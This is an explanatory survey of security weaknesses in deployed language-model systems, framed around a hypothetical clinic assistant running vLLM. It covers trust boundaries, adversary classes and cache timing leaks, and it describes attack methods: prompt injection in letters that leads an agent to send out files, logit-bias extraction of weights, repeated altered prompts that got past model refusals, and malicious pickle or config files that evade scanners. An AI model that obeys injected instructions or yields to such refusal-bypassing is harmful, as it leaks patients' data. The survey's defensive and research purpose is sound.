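# System-level security vulnerabilities of deployed large language models

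## The parts of a deployed language model system and the boundaries between them

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and needs other software to run. One program loads the weights onto a graphics processor (GPU), another accepts requests over a network, and others fetch documents, check passwords or run tools. System-level security concerns weaknesses in this surrounding software, its configuration and the hardware it runs on. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses without tricking the model. Most of the surrounding programs are ordinary software with ordinary bugs, but they handle everything that users type and every file that the model can reach.

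What counts as part of the system is partly a matter of choice. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the model together with the software components that put it to use, such as user interfaces, databases and input filters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also includes the human operators. The broader definition is better for security purposes, since an employee with access to the logs can read as much as an intruder.

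### A clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant for its doctors but would rather not send patient records to an AI company. It downloads a model from a public hub, a website where anyone can publish model files, and rents a GPU from a cloud company. On that machine it runs vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server (the program that loads a model, schedules requests and returns the generated text). A gateway between the doctors and the server checks who is making each request and holds the API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to each other. The assistant can search a store of patient documents and use a tool that runs Python code for arithmetic and charts.

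### The path of one request

Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's last three letters and a chart of the kidney results. The browser encrypts the request and sends it to the gateway, which checks the doctor's login and passes the request to the assistant's application code. The application assembles the prompt, meaning all the text the model will read: the clinic's standing instructions (the system prompt), the doctor's request, the three letters and a description of the Python tool. People outside the clinic wrote much of this text.

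vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes a server that divides its work among separate processes. An API server process receives the request and splits the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model handles as numbers. An engine core process schedules the requests. One worker process per GPU holds the weights and does the arithmetic. With default settings, the server needs three processes for the clinic's single GPU and six for one model spread over four GPUs on the same machine.

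Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The server stores these in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

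The cache takes up a lot of memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size per request as 2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes, for L layers, H key-value heads (parallel units within a layer) of dimension D, S tokens and b bytes per number. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, so at 2 bytes per number its cache takes 320 KiB per token. A prompt of 128K tokens then takes about 40 GiB, half the memory of an 80 GiB GPU, and a hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens each take nearly 1 TiB.

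Costs this high push operators to share the cache between requests. vLLM stores the cache in fixed-size blocks, and requests that begin with the same tokens can use the same blocks. SGLang, another open-source inference server, keeps the stored pieces in a tree, finds the longest one that matches the start of a new prompt, and computes only the rest. Every question at the clinic starts with the same standing instructions, so reuse saves work. But it also means that one doctor's question can change how fast the server answers another doctor a minute later.

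Requests also share the GPU's time. The server groups them into a batch and computes one token for each answer in progress in a single pass through the network. With continuous batching, requests can join or leave after every pass. According to *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), the slowest operation in a pass determines how long that pass takes for every request in it, so one user's very long prompt delays everyone's answers. Some engines reduce this delay by splitting long prompts into chunks.

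Each new token travels back along the path the request took. The server converts it to text and sends it immediately, so the doctor sees the answer appear piece by piece. This is called streaming. Encryption hides the words in transit, but someone watching the network can still see each packet's timing and size.

Producing the chart requires an extra call to the model. The model cannot run a program, so it writes one in a format that marks it as a request to use the tool. The application recognises the format, passes the program to the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the inference server again. Engineers call a model that works in this kind of loop an agent. An agent can affect the world only through software that reads its output and acts on it, and a designer can program that software to block requests.

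### The vocabulary of protection

Security engineers traditionally protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. At the clinic, confidentiality means that only authorized people can access the letters, the doctors' questions and the API keys. Integrity means that no one alters the records, the model or the instructions that reach a tool without authority. Availability means that the assistant answers when a doctor needs it, at a cost the clinic can afford. Natanzi and Tang add five more aims, including accountability and control over what an agent may do.

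A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parties that do not trust each other. A designer wants a reference monitor there, a component that checks each requested action against a policy before allowing it. The monitor has to check every action, and real systems tend to fall short of this. The developers of vLLM warn that the server's API key protects only addresses under certain prefixes, and that the same server exposes many other sensitive functions with no authentication. An earlier version of vLLM's *Security* guide lists a function that pauses all text generation among the unprotected ones. The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a server that stands in front of the inference server, lets through only the functions that users need and blocks the rest. The clinic's gateway can do this job, provided that nobody can reach the inference server by another route.

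A check can also fail where it does apply. Public catalogues give each known software vulnerability a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, usually with a severity score from 0 to 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a fault in vLLM from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 that let callers use the API without the key. Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's machine over a network, is worse than unauthorized use of the model. Such a program on the clinic's GPU server could copy the doctors' questions as they arrive.

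NIST, the US standards agency, defines *least privilege* in its glossary as giving each component only the access its task needs. This limits the damage a failure can do. The Python tool needs one patient's kidney results to draw the chart, but it does not need the rest of the document store or access to the internet.

The *trusted computing base (TCB)*, as NIST defines it, is all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. If these parts fail, so does the security guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that the model should stay outside the TCB, and that the TCB should include the operating system, the policy, the reference monitor and the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic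 Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many existing systems the model has become a central part of the TCB. The clinic would be in this position if its only protection for other patients' letters were a line in the system prompt forbidding the model to reveal them. Even if a monitor correctly refuses 99% of improper requests, attackers can search for the 1% it allows.

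### Five boundaries

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a systematization published in November 2026, gives the fullest account of where these boundaries run. It studies model-as-a-service, in which a provider hosts a model and customers call it over a network. It classes the clinic's arrangement, in which the customer controls the environment where the weights run, as a private deployment, which is common in healthcare. Some of the paper's five boundaries sit in unusual places in a private deployment.

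The boundary between client and interface is the easiest to find. Everything an outside caller can learn or influence passes through it. The caller sends prompts and receives tokens, can observe when the tokens arrive, and on some services also receives the model's probabilities for each token. At the clinic, this boundary runs through the gateway.

Another boundary separates tenants, the customers or accounts that share a service or machine. The doctors are tenants of one inference server. Their requests share a batch and perhaps a cache, even though a doctor in one department may have no right to see what a doctor in another asks. If the cloud company divides the physical GPU among several customers, the clinic also shares hardware with outsiders. Zhou and colleagues exclude general hardware security from their study, but the clinic has to consider it.

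The prompt contains a boundary that a network diagram does not show. It separates the developer's instructions, the user's input and third-party content, in decreasing order of privilege. In the doctor's request, these are the clinic's standing instructions, the doctor's question and the letters.

At the boundary between customer and provider, the customer sends data and receives an answer and some claims, such as which model ran and how many tokens it used. The clinic runs its own server on a machine owned by another company, so nobody bills it by the token, and the boundary is between the clinic and that company. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK* that such a platform owner can have access to privileged software, such as device drivers, or to the hardware itself. Unless the hardware prevents it, the company's administrators could read patient letters while the GPU processes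 them.

The last boundary is between the provider and its suppliers. The clinic is its own provider, so it depends on whoever published the model on the hub and on the developers of vLLM and every library vLLM uses.

The map has no separate boundary where the model's output becomes an action, such as when the application runs the Python program. Zhou and colleagues treat controls on tool calls as a way to defend the boundary inside the prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a separate action boundary, which includes file access, command execution and network traffic. This boundary seems necessary for a system with tools.

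### Six kinds of adversary

Zhou and colleagues pair the boundaries with six classes of adversary, defined by their access. One class relies on side channels, learning information from timing, size or resource use without reading the content of a response. The table adds a clinic case for each class.

| Adversary | Access | Boundary crossed | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Sends prompts and reads the replies | Client and interface; inside the prompt | Someone with a stolen staff login |
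| Customization user | Uploads data for further training of the model | Client and interface | Nobody, while the clinic offers no such training |
| Content injector | Controls documents, web pages, e-mails or tool responses that enter the prompt | Inside the prompt | The sender of a letter with hidden instructions |
| Side-channel observer | Measures timing on a shared server, or watches encrypted traffic | Tenant and tenant; client and interface | A user who times the replies, or an eavesdropper on the network |
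| Provider or intermediary | Sees all prompts, outputs and server settings | Customer and provider | An administrator at the cloud company |
| Supply-chain attacker | Controls training data, model files or the code that loads them | Provider and supplier | The publisher of a tampered model |

The classes are not ordered by strength. A side-channel observer reads nothing directly but can learn about other tenants, while a provider sees everything on its own machines but nothing on the customer's. One person can also belong to several classes. Behavioural attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injection made up the largest share of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, but their worked example involves several boundaries. Instructions on an attacker's web page enter an application's prompt, and the agent then sends the prompt's contents to the attacker. Another tenant recovers the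 system prompt by timing the cache, and a reseller swaps in a cheaper model and overstates the token count. A defence against any one of these attacks would not stop the other three.

### Why nothing enforces the boundary inside the prompt

The clinic can install a safeguard at each of the other four boundaries: a login check, a separate cache for each user, encrypted memory, or a signature on a downloaded file. It cannot do the same inside the prompt, because the instructions, the question and the letters reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Applications insert markers between them, but the markers are tokens too, and training makes the model tend to respect them but does not guarantee it. During prefill, the model processes each token using the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. By the time the model begins its answer, a sentence in a hospital's letter and a sentence in the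 clinic's instructions have both fed the same calculation, and the server has no step at which it could block one and allow the other. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a document, web page or tool result that the model follows as if its user had written it.

Older systems solved a similar problem at a lower layer. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and then refuse to execute anything in it. Databases offer prepared statements, which fix the structure of a command before the values arrive, so a malicious value cannot become a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* draws both comparisons. Language models have no equivalent, and training them to keep instructions and data apart has worked badly against determined attackers. Zhou and colleagues cite a test by Nasr and others of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injection. Attacks tailored to each defence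 got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% against most, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero.

Perfect separation would not solve the problem either, because agents should follow some of the instructions they find. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a tool's documentation has to change an agent's behaviour for the agent to use the tool. They compare this with web browsers, which routinely run scripts from unknown sources. However, a browser can identify the address a script came from and confine the script with fixed rules, whereas an agent seldom has reliable information about who wrote an instruction.

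Designers can still enforce the boundary from outside the model. In CaMeL, one of the systems that Zhou and colleagues review, a privileged model writes a program from the user's question alone. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, while another model reads the untrusted text but cannot choose tools. A hidden instruction in a letter might then spoil the doctor's summary, but it could not make the assistant use a tool that the doctor's question did not require. This design makes the system less flexible, because it cannot carry out a task whose next step depends on what an untrusted document says. If a doctor told the assistant to do whatever the hospital's letter asked, the assistant could not do it, and the doctor would have to read the letter.

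## How a system-level flaw differs from an attack on the model

A patient's letter could leak from the clinic's assistant because the gateway failed to check a login, or because someone found a wording that got the model to ignore its instructions. The harm to the patient is the same either way. An update to the clinic's software can fix the login check, but it can't make the model immune to clever wording.

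An attack exploits a system-level flaw if it would still work against a model that behaved perfectly, refusing everything it should refuse and ignoring every instruction hidden in a document. An attack that would fail against such a model is a model-level attack. Developers can usually fix system-level flaws by changing the software and hardware around the model, and counter model-level attacks by training the model differently. There are exceptions in both directions, since changing the model can fix some system-level flaws and changing the surrounding software or hardware can stop some model-level attacks.

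| | Code can enforce the fix | The fix has to come from training |
|---|---|---|
| Works against a perfect model | A model file that runs a program when the clinic opens it | Private text that the model memorised, which someone draws out by training it further |
| Needs the model to misbehave | A letter with hidden instructions that lead the assistant to run a harmful command | A jailbreak that gets dangerous medical advice |

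A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, so it would fail against a model that always refused as trained. Developers can also filter a model's inputs and outputs, but Zhou and colleagues point out that such a filter often uses a language model too, so an attacker can target the model and the filter together.

Some flaws are plainly system-level. A model file that runs code causes harm before the model produces any tokens. A user can time replies to find out what another doctor asked, whatever the answers contain, and the clinic can stop this by giving each user a separate cache.

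Vulnerability to bit flips is also a system-level flaw because the remedy is in the hardware, even though the result looks like a badly behaved model. Another customer on the same GPU may be able to disturb its memory until some bits of the stored weights change, and the model then gives wrong answers. The weights could have been perfect when the clinic loaded them, and training cannot protect them from an attacker who overwrites them afterwards.

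### A layer of weights recovered through an API

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that ordinary customers could compute part of a closed model's weights from the numbers its API returned, even though the model itself was working correctly.

The last step of a language model multiplies the hidden state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix W that has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. This gives l scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. One of Meta's LLaMA models, for example, has h = 4,096 and l = 32,000, so every list of 32,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W. Once someone has collected the logits for more than h different prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones, so counting the independent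 lists gives h. A standard factorization of the collected lists then gives W, except for an unknown h × h transformation.

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned logits. But OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. A large bias could push any four tokens into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. Softmax turns the logits in one answer into log-probabilities by shifting them all by the same amount. Subtracting the reference token's log-probability from another token's cancels that shift, and subtracting the known bias then gives the difference between their original logits.

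Recovering the final layer cost about $4 in queries for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. It also revealed the models' hidden sizes, 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had not published. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the hidden size, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the whole final layer of one version would cost about $2,000. They saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, and no immediate practical harm from the final layer being exposed.

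The attack works on a perfect model, so it counts as a system-level flaw, even though the code had no bugs and the API returned what its designers intended. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Forbidding customers to combine the bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not prevent it. One variant that used the bias alone still needed only 3.7 queries per logit. Owners can also alter the model after training. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, whose hidden size is 768, look like a model of size 1,024 by adding columns to W that carried random noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) develops a related defence that perturbs the logits to hide the hidden size.

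### Text that the model has memorised

Language models reproduce some of their training text word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 by giving each the opening of a book and asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. Claude reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel in long, nearly exact passages, compared with 76.8% for Gemini, 70.3% for Grok and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less of the book.

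A matching passage does not by itself prove memorisation, because a model may reproduce a text that is merely predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) includes a case in which ChatGPT exactly reproduced original prose that was not in its training data. The paper proposes measuring how likely the model is to generate comparable text from outside the training data, and counting a sequence as memorised only if its probability exceeds that baseline. A model might produce a stock phrase from a hospital letter by chance, but is very unlikely to produce a nearly complete novel.

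Extracting memorised text is a model-level attack if a perfectly behaved model would refuse to recite it. Two of the four models did refuse until a jailbreak got past them, but refusal leaves the text in the weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), production models that were trained further on one author's work reproduced memorised passages by unrelated authors. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words did not appear in two large collections of web text, while 80 of the 81 test books were in known collections of pirated books. This suggests that the models had trained on complete copies. A provider can restrict who may train its models further and filter outputs, but neither measure removes the text.

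The clinic would face this problem if it trained its model on old patient letters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such customization data is at greater risk than the huge corpus used to train the original model, because it is small and repetitive. They also cite work by Debenedetti and others in which two protective measures, removing duplicates from the training data and filtering outputs, opened side channels that broke privacy guarantees proven for the model alone, so a fix meant to protect the model can create a flaw in the system around it.

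### Why prompt injection falls on both sides

Suppose a letter contains hidden text telling the assistant to send files to an outside address by running a shell command, which is an instruction to the operating system. A perfect model would ignore the text, so this is an attack on the model. But the harm occurs only when the Python tool runs the command. Without network access, the tool cannot send the files, whatever the model writes.

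The letter and the clinic's instructions reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so training cannot guarantee that the model will ignore the hidden text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers not to expect a cure like the one prepared statements provided for SQL injection, a once common attack that slips commands into a website's database. The article instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model can always be confused, so the article advises limiting what the model can do.

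On this view, an injection that the model follows may still not count as a security failure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines the aim as preventing prohibited actions, so an action that the system blocks before it runs is not a violation. This definition is sensible for commands and file transfers, but it covers less than the clinic needs. If the hidden text in the letter tells the assistant to leave a drug allergy out of its summary, there is no forbidden action to block, because the application is supposed to display a summary. Only a more resistant model or an attentive doctor can prevent or catch the omission, even if code can stop another attack in the same letter.

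### How the two kinds behave

A malicious model file normally runs its program every time someone opens it with the vulnerable software. A jailbreak may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, because models usually choose their words partly at random. On the Harry Potter test, the altered requests got past Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 258 attempts and past GPT-4.1 after 5,179. Timing attacks also target the system, but they have to deal with noise and often need repeated measurements.

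The main question about a software flaw is whether an attacker can exploit a given version, but because model outputs are random, researchers measure jailbreaks by an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests that got a compliant answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these rates are not comparable. The chance of success rises with the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p = 1% and K = 392.

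Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first method was credited with the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second had a single response. They then sent a set of harmful requests, unaltered, to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and got at least one compliant answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though that study judged success somewhat differently.

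A program often judges which answers are harmful, and its errors can make equally vulnerable models look different. Suppose attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and the program judges about 80% of the answers from each model correctly. If its errors are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly missed successes on the other, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%. Some of the requests were also not harmful to begin with, such as a question in one set about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

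A low success rate is therefore little comfort to the clinic if an attacker can keep trying. Limiting the number of attempts helps, and the limit should be enforced in code.

The clinic can repair many system-level flaws itself. For instance, it can install vLLM 0.22.0 to close the hole that let callers in without a key. If someone finds a jailbreak, the clinic can train the model further or switch to another, but it will then have to measure the attack success rate again, and the rate is unlikely to be zero. Customers of a hosted service have to wait for the provider to fix either kind of problem, although they can still restrict their own tools.

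Disclosure differs for the same reason. A software advisory typically names the affected versions, the type of weakness and the version that fixes it. Carlini and colleagues could follow a similar pattern. They obtained OpenAI's permission before extracting weights, warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and published after OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs. Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the book extraction on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days. By then Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own chat interface, but the method still worked on some of the systems, so there was no fixed version for an advisory to name.

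### What 295 security advisories contain

Published advisories give some idea of which flaws turn up in practice. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's advisory database for entries from January 2025 to January 2026 containing words such as "llm", "openai" or "vllm". They found 295 entries, covering 133 software packages, and counted them by type of weakness using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure.

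Code injection, in which a program runs text that an attacker supplied, was the most frequent type, with 24 entries. Command injection and unsafe deserialization had 22 each. Deserialization means rebuilding program objects from stored or transmitted bytes, which in some formats can run code. A narrower category of command injection had 19 entries, as did cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of implementation weakness specific to language models. About four in five of the flaws had a fix when they collected the data.

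The keyword search also caught 35 advisories about packages that have little to do with language models, but these don't seem to have hidden anything new among ordinary bugs. In a random sample of 100 of the other 260 advisories, the most common types of flaw were much the same.

They also labelled those 100 advisories with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks from a software security non-profit. An advisory could have several labels. Supply-chain risk applied to 44, excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) to 20 and prompt injection to 18. Ten of the 18 prompt injection cases also involved excessive agency. In a typical case, text in a prompt shaped the arguments of a tool, and the tool passed them to a command without checking them. The CWE label records only the missing check, so someone searching the database by weakness type would not learn that a model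 was involved.

The finding that nothing new emerges is therefore limited. The coding mistakes are familiar, but people filing advisories choose from an existing catalogue, so they could put a new kind of flaw in the closest existing category. The sample also contains only flaws that someone found and disclosed on GitHub. Jailbreaks rarely get an advisory, and a company that fixes its own hosted service may never publish one. The counts also don't measure how often attackers use each weakness.

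### Flaws that need the model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, asked whether an exploit needs the model to do something. They collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays rewards for finding flaws in AI software. Five security researchers read the records and traced how each attack worked. They judged that 2,772 had nothing to do with language models. Another 75 affected systems built around a model but could be exploited without it, and exploiting the other 41 required the model.

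Twenty of the 41 involved a program running code or expressions the model had written. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, had this flaw in a feature for solving mathematical problems. Seven involved database queries written by the model, and seven involved tools it chose or supplied with arguments. The rest came from displaying or parsing the model's output unsafely. One of these was in the part of vLLM that reads tool calls, which the clinic's assistant might use.

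An attack can depend on the model without making it misbehave. Someone can ask a mathematics feature for code instead of a sum, and a model that supplies the code is arguably doing its job. The mistake is running that code without restrictions. So some of the 41 may be system-level flaws in the strict sense, even though the attack passes through the model.

Of the 41 flaws, 51% had the highest severity rating, a larger share than among flaws that do not need the model. Ma and colleagues give the difference as 15.5% in their abstract and 28.8% in their analysis, so only its direction is reliable. Such flaws may not be rare in assistants like the clinic's, even though they make up only 41 of the 2,888, because many of the 230 components are general machine-learning tools and the researchers left out unclear cases.

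Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could repair the flaws, using 20 combinations of agent and model. A repair counted only if it blocked the attacks and kept the software working. On average, the agents fixed 25.8% of the 41 flaws that need the model, 10.8 percentage points less than for the other 75. The developers' own repairs were also longer for the flaws that need the model, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for the others. Controlling separately for programming language, severity or year did not remove the gap. Controlling for everything together made it smaller, but they give no margin of error for that estimate. The four models came out between 2024 and spring 2026, so newer ones may repair more flaws in both groups.

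Ma and colleagues tested whether the surrounding code stayed safe by replaying fixed malicious outputs in place of a live model, as if an attacker had already manipulated the model. This makes the tests repeatable, but they don't show how easily an attacker could get a real model to produce those outputs.

LlamaIndex, a toolkit that connects models to data, ran database queries written by a model, so an attacker could use the ATTACH DATABASE command to create files on the machine. In one failed repair, the agent blocked queries containing suspicious words, so it also rejected harmless ones with "attach" in a name. The developers instead made the database block the operation itself, which stops the attack however the model words the query.

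## Model files and inference servers that run an attacker's code

Before the clinic's assistant can answer a question, vLLM has to open a model file that a stranger published. Once running, the server reads messages from the gateway, its own worker processes and, in larger installations, other machines. An attacker who controls the file or one of these messages can sometimes run their own program on the server.

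### Why opening a model file can run code

Loading a saved model involves deserialization, and Python's built-in tool for saving and rebuilding objects is pickle. The weights are only arrays of numbers, but researchers often want to save other Python objects with them, such as custom layers. Pickle can handle these because a pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object as well as its data.

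*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how Python carries out the instructions in a model file. A small interpreter reads them in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, from which it takes the most recent item first. Most instructions do routine work, such as adding an entry to a list. But GLOBAL imports a function that the file names, and REDUCE calls a function with arguments that the file also supplies. A harmless model file can use these two instructions to call a function that rebuilds an array, while a malicious one uses them to call a function that passes commands to the operating system.

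The interpreter treats both calls alike, so the attacker's command runs during loading, with all the permissions of whoever loaded the model. *Beyond F1* (2026), a comparison of tools for scanning model files, cites the warning in Python's documentation that unpickling untrusted data can run arbitrary code. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, nevertheless relies on pickle. Its saved models, or checkpoints, are usually ZIP archives with a pickle file inside.

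Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest model hub, stores no instructions. A safetensors file lists each array's name, type and shape, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the file cannot make it import or call a function. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) attributes the danger of pickle to a trade-off between flexibility and security. Safetensors gives up that flexibility, so it can store a custom layer's weights but not its code.

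Pickle is still common. In July 2024 Zhao, Hou and colleagues found that over 55% of the models they scanned on Hugging Face used pickle or a closely related format. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). The two samples differ too much to measure a decline, although the publishers of popular new models seem to prefer safer formats. Older files also stay in use. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a finding that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

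People who need pickle files can restrict the loader. PyTorch's weights_only mode refuses to import any function outside an approved list, but this stops some harmless models from working. According to Qin and colleagues, PickleBall, a research tool that takes a similar approach, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. The failures included 36 of the 51 YOLO models tested, which are image-recognition models that need unapproved functions to rebuild some of their parts. Restriction can also fail to stop an attack. CVE-2025-32434, published in April 2025, let a crafted file run code in PyTorch even with weights_only switched on.

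### Malicious models on a public hub

Zhao, Hou and colleagues looked for files that attackers had published. They worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face's public content, and built a scanner, MalHug, to monitor the copy for three months.

MalHug extracts code from a file without running it. For a pickle file, it disassembles the instructions, finds those that import or call functions, and recovers any program text they contain. It does much the same for models saved with Keras, another neural network library, whose Lambda layers can hold Python code. It also collects the loading scripts that come with some datasets, which at the time ran by default on the user's computer. MalHug then traces how data moves through the recovered code. For example, a script that reads the user's login name and sends it to an outside address is suspicious,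 though reading the name or contacting a website may be harmless on its own. MalHug also uses pattern-matching rules to look for malicious commands that this tracing would miss, and researchers reviewed the flagged code by hand.

The scan covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, 179.4 terabytes in all. It found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800, of which 76 used pickle variants and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. It also found 9 malicious dataset scripts. Only 6,578 datasets had a script, so about one in 730 of those was malicious, a higher rate than for models.

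Some of the 91 models were harmless demonstrations by security researchers, but others were real attacks. One account had published ten models that gave a remote attacker control of a user's computer as soon as the user loaded them, and a dataset script stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser. Nobody has a complete list of malicious files on the hub, so the number the scan missed is unknown.

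A simpler scanner that looks for the names of dangerous functions can flag harmless files, because they use many of the same functions. MalHug's first filter found 3,775 uses of the risky function getattr in models, and closer inspection found that none were malicious. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses to check uploads, on 706 harmless files, and it flagged 177 of them.

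Name-based scanners can also miss attacks. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. Qin and colleagues found that a file can alter the table and then use an innocent-looking number to reach a dangerous function. When they tested three existing scanners on such files, PickleScan caught them, ModelScan missed every one, and Fickling could not process any. None of the three could process another set of files, which packed the pickle data in unusual ways that machine-learning libraries can still open.

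Their own scanner, DITTO, follows the interpreter's steps without carrying out the dangerous ones, then judges each call by its context. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Even so few errors would be a problem across a whole hub, because malicious files are so rare. At that rate, the 2024 scan of about 363,000 pickle-based models would have produced some 2,500 false alarms alongside the 76 malicious files. A clinic that downloads one or two models would lose only a few minutes to a false alarm, and refusing pickle files altogether is simpler.

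### Code execution through a configuration file

Suppose the clinic accepts only safetensors files. Loading the weights can no longer run code, but the server also needs config.json, a separate file in which the publisher gives the type of model, the number of layers and other settings. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, uses these settings to assemble the model from the library's own code. If a model needs code that the library lacks, the publisher can include it, but Transformers is supposed to run it only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The option is off by default, and many organisations forbid their staff to turn it on.

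In early 2026 Pluto Security found a way around the trust_remote_code option in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372). The library copied every field in config.json into its internal settings, including fields its developers had meant only for the library's own use. One of these fields selected the code for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. If the value looked like the name of a repository on the hub, the library downloaded a Python package from there and imported it, which ran code in the package. Hugging Face had built this feature for sharing fast attention code, and the feature did not check trust_remote_code.

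An attacker therefore needed only one extra line in config.json and a second repository holding the package. The model then loaded normally, with no warning. The library's developers had foreseen part of the danger and overwrote the public version of the field when reading a downloaded file. However, they removed the internal version only when writing a file, which did not stop the attack.

The flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user has installed the optional kernels package. Version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, fixes it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public advisory database, lists all versions before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto gives a narrower range because the vulnerable code first appeared in 4.56.0. Pluto rated the severity at 9.6, and Hugging Face lowered it to 7.8.

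Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package over the same period. The smaller number is a better guide to how many installations an attacker could have reached, although neither is a count of separate machines. Pluto counters that the package is most common on GPU servers, which tend to hold valuable credentials.

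Hugging Face released the fix ten days after Pluto's first report, but the public CVE entry did not appear for another 81 days. Until then, the only notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned a security vulnerability among routine changes. A careful administrator at the clinic could have read the notes and seen no reason to hurry. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

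Other flaws have bypassed the same option. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) describes one in Transformers 5.2.0, where the configuration file for LightGlue, an image-matching model, could override the user's choice and turn trust_remote_code back on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes a similar bypass in the vLLM code that reads configurations (CVE-2025-66448). The attacker again needed two repositories, but the victim only had to load a model from one of them.

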